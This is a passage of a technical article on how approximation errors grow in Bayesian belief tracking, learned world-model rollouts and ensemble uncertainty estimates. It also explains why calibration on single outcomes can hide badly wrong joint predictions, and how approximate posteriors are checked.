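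Observations may account for part of the difference. When Boyen and Koller left them out, the error settled at a constant level that was typically much higher than the average error with observations. The theorem does not account for this benefit, because it assumes only that observations do not increase the error on average.

### Surprising evidence

A single observation can make a small error much larger. Suppose a fault has a probability of 1%, but the tracker's approximate belief gives it 0.1%. The divergence is 0.014 nats. An alarm then sounds, which happens in 99% of cases with the fault and 1% of cases without it. The correct probability of a fault is then 50%, but the tracker's is 9%, and the divergence has risen to 0.56 nats. Because the alarm sounds only about 2% of the time, the average divergence over both outcomes, alarm and no alarm, falls to 0.011 nats, consistent with the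 theorem.

The guarantee on expected error is therefore weakest after unlikely evidence, which is often when someone needs to act. Random change will shrink the error again, since the contraction theorem holds however far apart the beliefs are, but a decision made immediately after the alarm would use the 9% figure.

### When the system hardly changes

Rare, permanent faults make the mixing rate very small. If a component fails with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step and never recovers, the mixing rate g is 0.0001 and the error limit is 10,000 times e. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, also object that when an agent controls the system, the mixing assumption would have to hold whatever the agent does.

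Good observations can limit errors in place of random change. *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2007) uses a number v from 0 to 1 to measure how well observations distinguish between beliefs. When two beliefs differ, the probabilities they give to the next observation differ by at least v times as much. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a v of 0.5. Engineers can often raise v by adding sensors, even if they cannot change how the system behaves.

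Even-Dar and colleagues studied trackers whose model is slightly wrong, so errors can accumulate even with exact computation. They prove that the expected error stays bounded if v is above zero, but the bound is roughly proportional to the square root of the error per step. With 1,000 states, a v of 0.5 and a transition model that is wrong by 0.0001 nats per step, the bound is about 0.7 nats. This bound is much looser than the contraction theorem's would be with fast mixing, but it doesn't require any mixing.

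Even-Dar and colleagues mix a little of the uniform distribution into their tracker's belief at every step, which keeps the probability of every state from getting too close to zero. If a belief gives a possible state zero probability, no later observation can raise it, and a tiny probability can take a long time to recover. For example, if the true state has a probability of one in a trillion and each observation favours it by ten to one, it needs about 12 observations to reach even odds. The drawback of mixing is that it overstates the probability of states that are rarer than the added amount.

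Golowich and colleagues prove that when a tracker's observations are informative, the error from a wrong starting belief shrinks exponentially fast. The expected gap is multiplied by about 1 − v⁴ at each step, or 0.94 when v is 0.5. Starting errors can fade even in a system with no randomness if the observations are rich enough, according to *Stability of Non-linear Filter for Deterministic Dynamics* (2019).

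However, v can fall close to zero for combinations, just as the mixing rate does. Suppose 20 bits each have their own sensor with a v of 0.5. Under one belief the number of 1s is even, under another it is odd, and all the combinations possible under each belief are equally likely. The two beliefs have no combination in common, but the observations they predict differ by only 0.5²⁰ times as much as the beliefs do, or about one part in a million. The sensors therefore give almost no information about whether the number of 1s is even, even though they give good information about each bit.

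Observations can also make an error persist. Chigansky and Liptser note in *Stability of nonlinear filters in nonmixing case* that a tracker's starting belief may permanently affect its later beliefs even if the system is ergodic (it settles into the same long-run behaviour from any start). Suppose a dial with four positions either stays put or moves one place clockwise at each step, with equal probability, and the tracker observes only whether the dial's position is odd or even. The tracker can tell whenever the dial moves, but if it starts out unsure between positions 1 and 3, it can never determine which was right. If its starting odds were wrong, they stay wrong. Without the observations, the dial's random movement would soon make all four positions nearly equally likely from any start, so the error would fade.

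### Hypotheses that never change

Many questions are about something that does not change, such as which of two theories is true or how often a test gives false alarms. Two fixed hypotheses never lead to the same next state, so g is zero and the bound e/g is infinite. Suppose every simplification raises the odds of hypothesis A over hypothesis B by 1%. These errors multiply, so after 1,000 updates the odds are about 21,000 times too high. New data can outweigh this only if they favour B by more than 1% per observation on average. If the truth could instead switch between A and B with a 1% chance at each step, g would be 0.02 and the expected divergence would be at most 50 times e.

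Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive one at a time or all together. *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) points out that approximate updating generally loses this property, even with simple mean-field approximations. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) explains that when a model learns a series of tasks, each update relies on the latest approximate posterior, so errors in that posterior carry over to the next. The paper proposes using several earlier posteriors to reduce the influence of any one bad approximation.

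*Asymptotic Stability of the optimal filter for non-ergodic signals* considers systems that mix except for some fixed, unknown parameters. If a tracker uses the wrong parameter values, its error about the changing part of the system stays bounded. Under further conditions, if an exact tracker also learns the parameters, its starting belief eventually stops affecting its later beliefs.

The information a tracker keeps when it simplifies its beliefs can matter more than how often it simplifies them. *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems* (Hjort and Titterington, 2026; written in 2010) examines data from two known sources mixed in an unknown, fixed proportion. For example, a factory may want to know what fraction of its parts come from a bad supplier, using a test that flags 70% of that supplier's parts and 30% of the others. The tracker never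 learns for certain where a part came from.

A method called quasi-Bayes splits the credit for each part between the suppliers according to their current probabilities. Its estimate of the fraction converges to the truth, but its total count rises by one per part, as if the part's supplier were known. If the true fraction is one half, the standard deviation it reports after 1,000 parts is 0.016, when it should be 0.040. With an estimate of exactly 0.5, the tracker would put the probability that the fraction exceeds 0.58 at about 1 in 5 million, instead of the correct 1 in 47 or so. Variational inference is overconfident to the same degree.

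Hjort and Titterington show that a tracker can avoid this by matching both the mean and the variance of the exact result at each update. Its variance is then correct in the long run, even though it simplifies 1,000 times and g is zero. So when e/g is infinite, the theorem gives no guarantee, but a well-chosen simplification may still work.

Informative data can also reduce an inherited error. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) shows that for a single Gaussian quantity, an update multiplies an error in the prior mean by roughly the posterior variance divided by the prior variance, so an observation that halves the variance also roughly halves the error. But an overconfident tracker gives new data too little weight, so its errors last longer.

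Matching the mean and variance becomes harder with more than two sources, because the usual family of distributions for J proportions has only J adjustable numbers. That is too few to match all the variances and covariances when J exceeds two. Hjort and Titterington cite simulations with four sources in which a method close to moment matching did better than quasi-Bayes but was still somewhat overconfident. The results of a single pass also depend on the order of the data. Expectation propagation, a related method, revisits each observation until the answer settles, but it uses the same family of distributions, so it cannot match all the covariances either.

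## How far can a learned world model be trusted to look ahead?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to actions. An agent can use one to compare plans before acting. In a rollout, the model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, then uses that prediction as the new current state and predicts again.

A tracker, such as a robot estimating its position from camera images, receives a new observation at every step that can correct its mistakes. When the robot imagines its next 50 steps, it has no new images to correct its predictions. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) measured the difference on medical records. The model's predicted probabilities were best calibrated when it restarted from the patient's real data at each step, and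 calibration error generally grew as it predicted more steps from its own output.

Training can make the problem worse. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that many models learn only to predict one step from a real history. In a rollout, the models' inputs are their own slightly wrong predictions, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

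### How a one-step error grows

Suppose the true state follows a rule f, the model has learned a rule f̂, and both start from the same state and receive the same actions. After k steps the true state is x_k and the predicted state is x̂_k. The error at the next step has two parts:

f̂(x̂_k) − f(x_k) = [f̂(x̂_k) − f̂(x_k)] + [f̂(x_k) − f(x_k)].

The first bracket is the effect of starting from the wrong state. If L is the model's sensitivity, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, this part is at most L times the existing error. The second bracket is the error the model would make from the correct state, which is at most e. Writing E_k for the error after k steps gives E_{k+1} ≤ L E_k + e, and therefore

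E_H ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

For 50 steps, the limit is about 10e if L is 0.9, 50e if L is 1, and 1,160e if L is 1.1. When L is below 1, the limit never exceeds e/(1 − L), because old errors fade, as in the contraction theorem for trackers.

Better one-step accuracy adds little foresight when L is above 1. If a planner can tolerate an error of 100e and L is 1.1, the bound allows 25 steps. Making the model ten times as accurate extends this to only 48 steps. With L equal to 1, the same improvement would extend it from 100 steps to 1,000.

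A model can have low sensitivity and still be inaccurate. A model that always predicts the average state has an L of zero, so its errors never compound, but its one-step error is large. The bound assumes that e holds everywhere along the true path. A plan that uses unusual actions can lead to states with little training data, where the one-step error may be much larger.

Errors can compound across parts of a system even when they would fade in each part alone. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models that predict both the states of connected components and the connections between them. Errors about components cause errors about connections, and vice versa. Suppose each kind of error shrinks by 5% per step, but 10% of each also carries over into the other. Together they then grow by 5% per step. If each step also adds up to e of new error of each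 kind, the upper bound for each kind after 50 steps is about 209e, compared with 18e without the carryover.

### Which outcomes can one imagined step express?

The bound describes model error in the learned dynamics. A rollout can also contain inference error from how the program represents the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a ball is equally likely to go left or right around a post. If the program feeds the average of the two paths back into the model, the ball will hit the post in the rollout.

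The Dreamer agents, which learn behaviour from imagined rollouts, show a subtler case. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, describe DreamerV2, whose model has a recurrent state h that serves as memory and a random part z that describes the current image. The random part consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which gives about 10^48 combinations. At each imagined step, the network updates h from the previous h, z and action, and then draws z:

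P(z_t | h_t) = p₁(z_{t,1} | h_t) × p₂(z_{t,2} | h_t) × … × p₃₂(z_{t,32} | h_t).

This distribution is factorized, so one step can represent any joint outcome that h already determines. If the agent has pressed a button that opens a door and lights a lamp, h records the press and both variables take the right values. But if the door opens at random half the time, the lamp lights exactly when it opens, and separate variables describe the two, then half of the imagined outcomes will be impossible, such as an open door with a dark lamp. The same error occurred with the two agreeing bits.

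Recurrence preserves dependencies between steps. If the lamp lights one step after the door opens, the network's memory h already contains the sampled state of the door, so the prediction for the lamp can depend on it. But h also records any impossible combination the program has sampled, and the network may then have to continue from a situation that was absent from its training data.

Training can remove some dependencies by changing what each variable describes. A single variable with 32 values can represent five yes-or-no facts jointly, so one variable could cover both the door and the lamp. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which has a training loss that makes the variables easier to predict. This allows the model to use a factorized distribution for speed. Sharing a variable would cut the loss in the example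 from 1.39 nats to 0.69. But DreamerV3 stops minimizing the loss once it falls below 1 nat, so training may leave weaker dependencies in place.

To keep training stable, DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of the uniform distribution into the distribution of every variable. Each variable has 32 values, so no value can have a probability below 1 in 3,200, and a one-in-a-million event that corresponds to a single value would appear at least 300 times too often. Even if the network, before mixing, assigns all its probability to one value for each of the 32 variables, at least one variable takes some other value in about 27% of steps. The frequency of an event in imagined futures is therefore a poor estimate of its real probability.

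The agents still perform well. DreamerV2 did better with these categorical variables than with Gaussian ones on 42 of 55 Atari games and worse on 8. Its designers suggest one explanation, that a mixture of categorical distributions is again categorical, which lets the model predict several distinct futures. This is true of a single variable, but a mixture of product distributions over several variables is generally not a product. DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks. Both agents imagine only 15 or 16 steps at a time and use a learned estimate of future reward beyond that. With an L of 1.1, the error after 16 steps is at most 36e.

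Some newer models restore the missing dependencies by drawing the variables in several rounds, so later draws can depend on earlier ones. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) uses this approach because drawing one variable at a time is slow. GIT-STORM, the model in *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (2024), scored 13 on the Atari game Freeway, where DreamerV3 and the model GIT-STORM builds on both scored 0. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from a game score how much of the gain came from predicting joint outcomes more accurately.

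### How long do rollouts stay accurate?

*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of world model, all trained on the same randomly collected data. Each model received 10 real steps and then predicted the next 90. The physics tasks are deterministic and reveal the full state, so hidden information and chance cannot explain the errors. The table gives the mean squared error for four tasks. Their scales differ, so errors are comparable only within a column.

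| Model | Spinning object | Rotating object | Atari Pong | Robot arm stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (from DreamerV3) | 342 | 0.084 | 1,095 | 0.134 |
| Transformer | 64 | 0.023 | 546 | 0.085 |
| Neural ODE | 0.63 | 0.00000013 | 2,684 | 0.095 |
| Diffusion | 2.3 | 0.0012 | 333 | 0.227 |

The neural ODE, which learns equations of motion, was by far the most accurate on the two physics tasks and the least accurate on Pong, where the state can change abruptly. Its error started low but grew exponentially with the length of the rollout, as the bound allows when L is above 1. The errors of the other three models changed less. Li and colleagues suggest that these models gradually lose information about the starting state and rely instead on what they learned in general. A flat error curve can therefore mean a model was already inaccurate after a few steps. On the spinning task, errors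 even fell in longer rollouts, probably because the object comes to rest.

Total error can also mislead, because a plan may depend on only a few variables. In simulations from *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), noise in the variables relevant to a decision spread the imagined paths further apart with each step, while noise in the other variables left the relevant path unchanged.

The bound can be far too pessimistic. Song and Cai estimated the sensitivity of their models on seven kinds of network with 50 components each. When every component was connected to every other, the estimate was 225, which would allow an error to grow by a factor of more than 10^70 in 32 steps. Yet these networks had the lowest typical error, and none of the three runs diverged. All three runs diverged on networks with a few highly connected hubs, where the estimate was 24. The estimate multiplies together the most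 that each part of the model can stretch an error, but a real error may never point in the direction that each part stretches most.

A change in architecture can make much longer rollouts usable. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained agents on fixed datasets, with no practice in the real environment. Their system, NEUBAY, uses layer normalization, which rescales the network's k internal features to a fixed length before computing the change in state. If W is the matrix that turns those features into a change, one step can move the predicted state by at most √k‖W‖, and H steps by at most H√k‖W‖, so the limit grows linearly with H instead of exponentially.

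In a test on a simulated running robot, predictions diverged after about 10 steps without normalization but stayed bounded with it. Bounded predictions can still be wrong, so NEUBAY also trains 100 models and stops a rollout when their predictions differ more than they ever do on the training data. On most tasks, many rollouts lasted between 64 and 512 steps.

Stopping rollouts earlier made the agents worse. With a threshold that 10% of the training data would exceed, the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Short rollouts made the agents rely more on their estimates of reward beyond the last imagined step, and those estimates were far too high. A short horizon can therefore replace errors in the world model with errors in the reward estimates.

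NEUBAY's results were competitive but uneven. The best earlier method scored 83.6 on the locomotion datasets. On a set of maze tasks, NEUBAY scored 28.8, while the best other method that uses a world model scored 64.9. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing agents in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a system that has only recorded data.

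Training a model on its own rollouts is another remedy. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the Robotic World Model, which learns to simulate a four-legged robot from recordings. He compared training on the model's own predictions with training on one-step predictions from real data. After 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the one-step version's error was 5.9 times as large, and it was larger on all ten recordings when they were held out of training. On two of those recordings, the one-step version did worse than always predicting the average state. It was slightly better at predicting a single step. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), training on gradually longer rollouts also slowed error growth compared with training on eight-step rollouts.

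### Does disagreement between models reveal the error?

Many systems estimate their uncertainty by training an ensemble, a group of models with different starting weights or data, and measuring how much their predictions differ. This spread depends on how the program runs the rollouts, the multi-step predictions. Suppose each model has a constant bias in predicting how far a robot moves per step, and these biases have a standard deviation of b. If each model continues from its own predictions, the spread of the predictions after 100 steps is 100b. If the program picks a new model at random for every step, the biases partly cancel and the spread across rollouts is 10b. If it feeds the average prediction back to all the models, the spread stays at b.

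Only the first method keeps the dependence between a model's errors at different steps. The other two introduce an inference error that makes the system overconfident. NEUBAY avoids this error by using the same model throughout each rollout.

Singh found this overconfidence in a published follow-up to the Robotic World Model. The follow-up averages the predictions of five models and feeds the average back to all of them. If the errors were Gaussian and the spread among the five predictions were calibrated, 68% of errors would be smaller than the spread. After 100 steps, only 4.6% were. This rose to 33% when each model continued from its own predictions instead.

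The spread still ranked errors well. Its rank correlation with the actual error over 100 steps was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking. It therefore showed which of two predictions was riskier, but not how likely either was to be wrong by a given amount. No single correction factor could fix this, because the spread was too small by a factor of 6.6 after one step, 31 after 100 steps and 42 after 368.

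Rollouts don't explain all of the shortfall, since only 16% of errors were smaller than the spread after a single step. Each of the five models shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they tend to make the same mistakes. When Singh trained fully separate models, the spread was closer to the error but still too small. Even separate models can agree on a wrong answer if they learn from the same data.

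Each model also predicts a standard deviation σ as a measure of its uncertainty, and this estimate failed for a different reason. The training program draws a sample from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the true value y. If μ is the predicted mean, the average penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², so training pushes σ towards zero however noisy the data are. In the published model, the average error after one step was 1,827 times as large as σ.

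Using a separate correction factor for each number of steps brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%. But after 100 steps, only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, so errors larger than that were about three times as common as the corrected model predicted. A correction that works for typical errors can therefore understate the probability of rare ones. These measurements come from one robot walking in one way, and Singh did not test how the miscalibration affects the robot's behaviour.

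### When a planner finds the model's mistakes

A model that is well calibrated on typical predictions may not be well calibrated on the plans an agent chooses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimization can favour actions about which the model is too optimistic. A planner looks for the plan with the best predicted outcome, and a prediction can look good because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose 300 plans are equally good and the model's errors about them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will seem about 2.9 units better than it is. With 9,000 plans, the difference is about 3.8.

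Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example*, measured this effect in published world models. In each of 30 rounds, one of their planners tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and generates similar sequences for the next round. They executed the current plan after every round. On a task that requires going through a door in a wall, the predicted cost kept falling throughout, but the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

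In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the failure rate was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero, so a longer search does not always do harm.

The model's own predictions were almost no help in spotting failed plans. In Tian and colleagues' tests on the door task, predicted cost ranked a failed plan as more suspicious than a successful one 51% of the time, and the distance between the predicted final state and the training data did so 47% of the time, where chance is 50%. The planner had searched for plans with a convincing predicted ending, so the bad plans looked as normal as the good ones. Among problems that an earlier plan had solved, the final plan failed on 52%. Restricting actions to the range seen in training lowered this to 37% on this task.

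A better check compares the predicted states with the planned actions. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer, from two successive predicted states, the sum of the five actions between them. The planner penalizes any plan whose actions do not match that sum. On the door task, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and added 0.2% to the planning time. Most of the problem came from training data in which the recorded positions disagreed with the images, and a model fine-tuned on corrected positions reached 82%.

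Frequent replanning gives an agent fresh observations, but it does not remove the effect. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, an agent that replanned as it went succeeded 70% of the time without the check and 81% with it.

More powerful optimizers do not necessarily exploit a model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that sample action sequences with planners that follow the model's gradients, which might be expected to find those errors more easily. All of them overestimated their future reward by similar amounts, about 2 units when planning 10 steps ahead and about 2.5 at 30 steps. The paper attributes these overestimates to how the system learns to estimate future reward.

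## Can good answers to single questions hide bad answers to joint ones?

Two systems can agree on each question taken alone and still disagree enormously about combinations. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents that predict the tosses of a coin. The first believes the tosses are independent and each lands tails with probability 1/3. The second believes the coin always lands the same way, with a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, but the first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1/59,049, while the second gives it 1/3.

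Suppose a tester has thousands of coins from the same source and tosses each of them once. About a third land tails whichever agent is right, so both agents look calibrated. Tossing each coin twice would distinguish the agents, because one expects two tails from 1/9 of the coins and the other from 1/3. An agent can therefore be calibrated on single outcomes (marginal calibration) without being calibrated on combinations of them (joint calibration).

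### Decisions that depend on several outcomes

Wen and colleagues show the practical harm with a film service that recommends two films out of four and wants the customer to enjoy at least one. There are two equally common types of customer, and the service can't tell them apart. One type always enjoys film A and never film B, and the other always enjoys B and never A. Films C and D each have a 73% chance of pleasing one type and a 50% chance of pleasing the other. Averaged over customers, A and B each have a 50% chance of being enjoyed, and C and D each have a 62% chance.

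A service that ranks films by their marginals recommends C and D, and 13% of customers enjoy neither. Almost every customer would enjoy at least one of A and B, but multiplying the marginals gives a 25% chance that a customer enjoys neither.

An agent also needs joint predictions to judge what it could learn. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a fair coin with a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. An agent that wants as many heads as possible should toss the unknown coin once, keep it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one. Over 100 tosses, this plan yields about 75 heads on average, compared with 50 from the fair coin alone. An agent that sees only the marginals has no reason to prefer it.

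Wen and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent picks the best action according to an approximate joint distribution, its expected loss is at most √(2D), where D is the average KL divergence from the exact joint distribution to the approximate one. A divergence of 0.005 nats limits the expected loss to 0.1. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove that a system can have a small error on single predictions and still make decisions no better than random guesses, so accurate marginals don't guarantee a small loss.

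### Five parts with a common fault

Suppose a power surge strikes a machine with probability 0.01 and makes each of its five parts fail with probability 0.9. Without a surge, each part fails with probability 0.01. The parts have no other influence in common. The marginal probability that a given part fails is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0189.

The probability that all five fail is

0.01 × 0.9⁵ + 0.99 × 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.0059.

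Multiplying the five marginals gives 0.0189⁵, or about 2.4 in a billion, which is too low by a factor of about 2.4 million.

The product is wrong because each failure is evidence of a surge. After one part has failed, there is a 48% chance that a surge has struck, so the next part's probability of failing is 0.43 instead of 0.0189. The next part's probability of failing rises to 0.89 after two failures and 0.90 after three or four. Multiplying 0.0189 by these four conditional probabilities gives the correct 0.0059.

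A system that multiplies the marginals is nevertheless perfectly calibrated on every part. Its probabilities are also coherent, since they come from a valid joint distribution, so checking for Dutch books would not reveal the error. Even the KL divergence looks modest, at 0.12 nats, because it is an average over all outcomes and usually no part fails. At this divergence, the guarantee only limits the loss to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is little help when a decision depends on an event with a probability of 0.0059.

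Multiplying can overstate or understate the risk, depending on the question. The chance that at least one part fails is 5.9%, but multiplying gives 9.1%, so this machine looks too fragile if it needs every part. If it needs only one, multiplying makes it look far too safe, and the same happens with layers of safeguards that share a weakness.

A tester who records the parts' results together would soon notice the common fault, because all five fail together about once in 169 trials. A rarer surge is much harder to find. If it strikes once in 100,000 trials, it raises each part's failure rate only from 1% to 1.0009%, too little to notice. All five parts then fail together only about once in 169,000 trials, but that rate is still about 59,000 times the product of the marginals.

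When events exclude one another, multiplying their probabilities overstates the chance that they occur together. Suppose two programs take turns using a robot arm, and each has it 40% of the time. Multiplying gives a 16% chance that both are using it at once, but the true probability is zero. An engineer who relied on the 16% figure might pay for protection against a collision that cannot happen.

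### Seven methods that looked alike

Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed to find out whether common ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty give good joint predictions. Its artificial data come from a randomly generated network that assigns each point on a plane a probability for each of two labels. A method receives between 1 and 1,000 labelled points, then predicts the labels of new points, either one at a time or ten together. The score is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the method's predictions.

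Because the designers know how the data are generated, exact Bayesian inference would give the best possible average score, and any worse average comes from the method's approximations. Even exact inference would not score zero, because it would have only the training points to learn from.

| Method | Error on one label, nats | Error on ten labels, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
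| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop (variational) | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.122 | 0.947 |

On single labels, no method was significantly better than an ordinary network, and all accuracies were between 79.0% and 79.6%. On ten labels, the last three methods in the table were clearly better. A single network can only multiply its marginals, so its error on ten labels is roughly ten times its error on one. The Markov chain method came closest to exact inference but took orders of magnitude more computation.

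The only difference between the two ensembles is that one adds a prior function, a fixed random network, to each member, which keeps the members' predictions different where there is little data. Adding prior functions hardly changed the marginal predictions but greatly improved the joint ones, especially with small training sets.

Osband and colleagues then used all the methods except the Markov chain to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. The total reward an agent missed over 50,000 rounds was closely correlated with its method's error on ten labels, but not significantly correlated with its error on one label. Six methods are a small sample, and all the agents used the same rule for choosing actions, but the result agrees with the theory.

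### Why random test questions can miss the problem

The Testbed could detect these differences partly because its inputs have only two dimensions. Ten random points on a plane usually include some close neighbours, whose labels depend on the same unknown features. With many dimensions, the labels of random points tend to be only weakly related, so testing ten of them jointly reveals little more than ten separate tests.

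*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins. Each coin's probability of landing heads is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Two tosses of the same coin both land heads with probability 1/3, but a system that treats all tosses as independent gives 1/4. If each test draws ten coins at random from a bag of 1,000, replacing each coin after its toss, the same coin appears more than once in only 4.4% of tests, and the independent answer is exactly right in the rest.

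Dyadic sampling guarantees repeats by picking two inputs at random and drawing all ten test questions from them. With a single input, a system that believed all the coins had the same bias would get a perfect score, despite being useless for choosing between coins. In a simple classification problem with five or more dimensions, ten questions drawn this way were enough to separate an optimal system from one that always answered 50%, while even 10,000 random inputs could not separate them clearly.

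Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic and note that a system could do very well on it but badly on larger joint questions. For example, questions about pairs cannot reveal a parity rule that links three bits. On real datasets, dyadic sampling produced results similar to the Testbed's. The tuned methods had similar marginal scores but clearly different joint scores.

### Linking predictions through a shared random input

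An epistemic neural network produces joint predictions by adding a random input z, called the epistemic index. The program draws a value of z, uses it for every question, multiplies the resulting probabilities, and averages these products over many draws:

P(y₁, …, y_n) = average over z of [P(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × P(y_n | x_n, z)].

In the five-part machine, z would represent whether a surge has struck. Within each product, the parts are independent only for a given z, so they can still be strongly dependent in the average over z.

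Osband and colleagues added a small network of this kind, called an epinet, to a standard image classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the epinet barely changed the classifier's marginal predictions. The combined system made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, although it had fewer parameters than two of those classifiers.

A joint prediction can also reveal whether a system's probability is right for each case or is an average over cases it can't distinguish. Suppose half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, so the system gives heads a probability of 50%. That prediction is calibrated, but two tosses of the same coin both land heads 41% of the time, instead of the 25% expected from a fair coin. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of the coins' true probabilities around the prediction, so the true probabilities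 typically differ from it by the square root, 0.4.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) prove in *Experts Don't Cheat* that this works in general. A model that is calibrated on pairs of independent answers to the same question also correctly estimates how much the true probabilities vary around its predictions, a property they call second-order calibration. For images that people label differently, their models trained on two answers per question gave better estimates than existing methods. However, many important events happen only once, so they cannot supply a second answer.

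Joint tests are still not standard. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that mainstream evaluations consistently score a single predictive distribution, and that no protocol for scoring distributions over possible distributions is broadly accepted. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) also finds no common way to compare the different kinds of uncertainty estimate.

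### Checking a whole posterior

Scientists who fit complex models often need to check an approximate posterior without having the exact one. In simulation-based calibration, they draw parameter values from the prior, simulate data from them, and have the program draw, say, 99 samples from its posterior given those data. They then count how many samples fall below a parameter's true value. If the inference is exact, the true value is one more draw from the posterior, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Too many counts near 0 and 99 mean that the posterior is too narrow.

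Testers usually apply this check to each parameter separately, which tests only the marginals. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, tried it on a posterior over two quantities with correlation 0.8. Their approximation had the correct marginals but treated the quantities as independent. It passed the check on each quantity but failed on their sum, difference and product. The sum has a standard deviation of 0.95 and the difference 0.32 under the exact posterior, but both have a standard deviation of 0.71 under the approximation.

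A program that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes every check that uses only the parameters, because the true values come from the prior too. Modrák and colleagues address this by also ranking the likelihood, the probability of the data under each set of parameter values. This check detected the program's error after a handful of simulations, and the likelihood was also the first quantity to show the missing correlation. It is less sensitive to small errors. When a program ignored one of 20 data points, the discrepancy in the likelihood of the whole dataset was still small after 1,000 simulations.

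They prove that any wrong posterior would fail the check for some quantity. The quantity in their proof is the ratio of the correct posterior to the approximate one, which a tester could calculate only if they already knew the correct posterior. Even with well-chosen quantities, the check tests only the program's average performance across datasets. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that errors on some datasets can cancel errors on others, so a pass does not guarantee a correct posterior for the data a scientist has. Simulations from the model also can't show whether the model fits the world.

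Coverage tests check the joint posterior directly. A tester finds the smallest region that contains, say, 90% of the approximate posterior and counts how often the true values fall inside it. According to the practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), these tests can detect wrong correlations that tests of single parameters miss. But the program must calculate its posterior density, which many generative models cannot do. A program that returns the prior also passes.

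Lemos, Coogan and colleagues developed a test called TARP that needs only samples, described in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (2023). For each simulated case, the tester picks a reference point and finds what fraction of the posterior samples lie closer to it than the true values do. With exact inference, this fraction is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. They prove, under mild conditions, that a posterior that passes for every way of choosing the reference points must be correct. Some of these ways must make the reference points depend on the data, because a program that returns the prior passes under all the others.

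In practice, testers try only a few choices. *Posterior Inference of Hamiltonian Parameters from RIXS Spectroscopy* (2026), a physics study, used 5,000 simulated cases with one random reference point each, and also kept the single-parameter tests to help locate any failure. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) warns that limited numbers of simulations, samples and reference points weaken the test. Rare joint events are especially hard to test because they seldom appear among a few thousand simulated cases.

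A program can use importance weights to check its approximate posterior for a single dataset. It draws samples from the approximation, weights each one as in importance sampling, and estimates how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) proposes using this estimate, called k̂, to judge how well variational inference fits a joint distribution. By the usual thresholds, a k̂ below 0.5 is good, up to 0.7 is acceptable, and anything higher is a warning.

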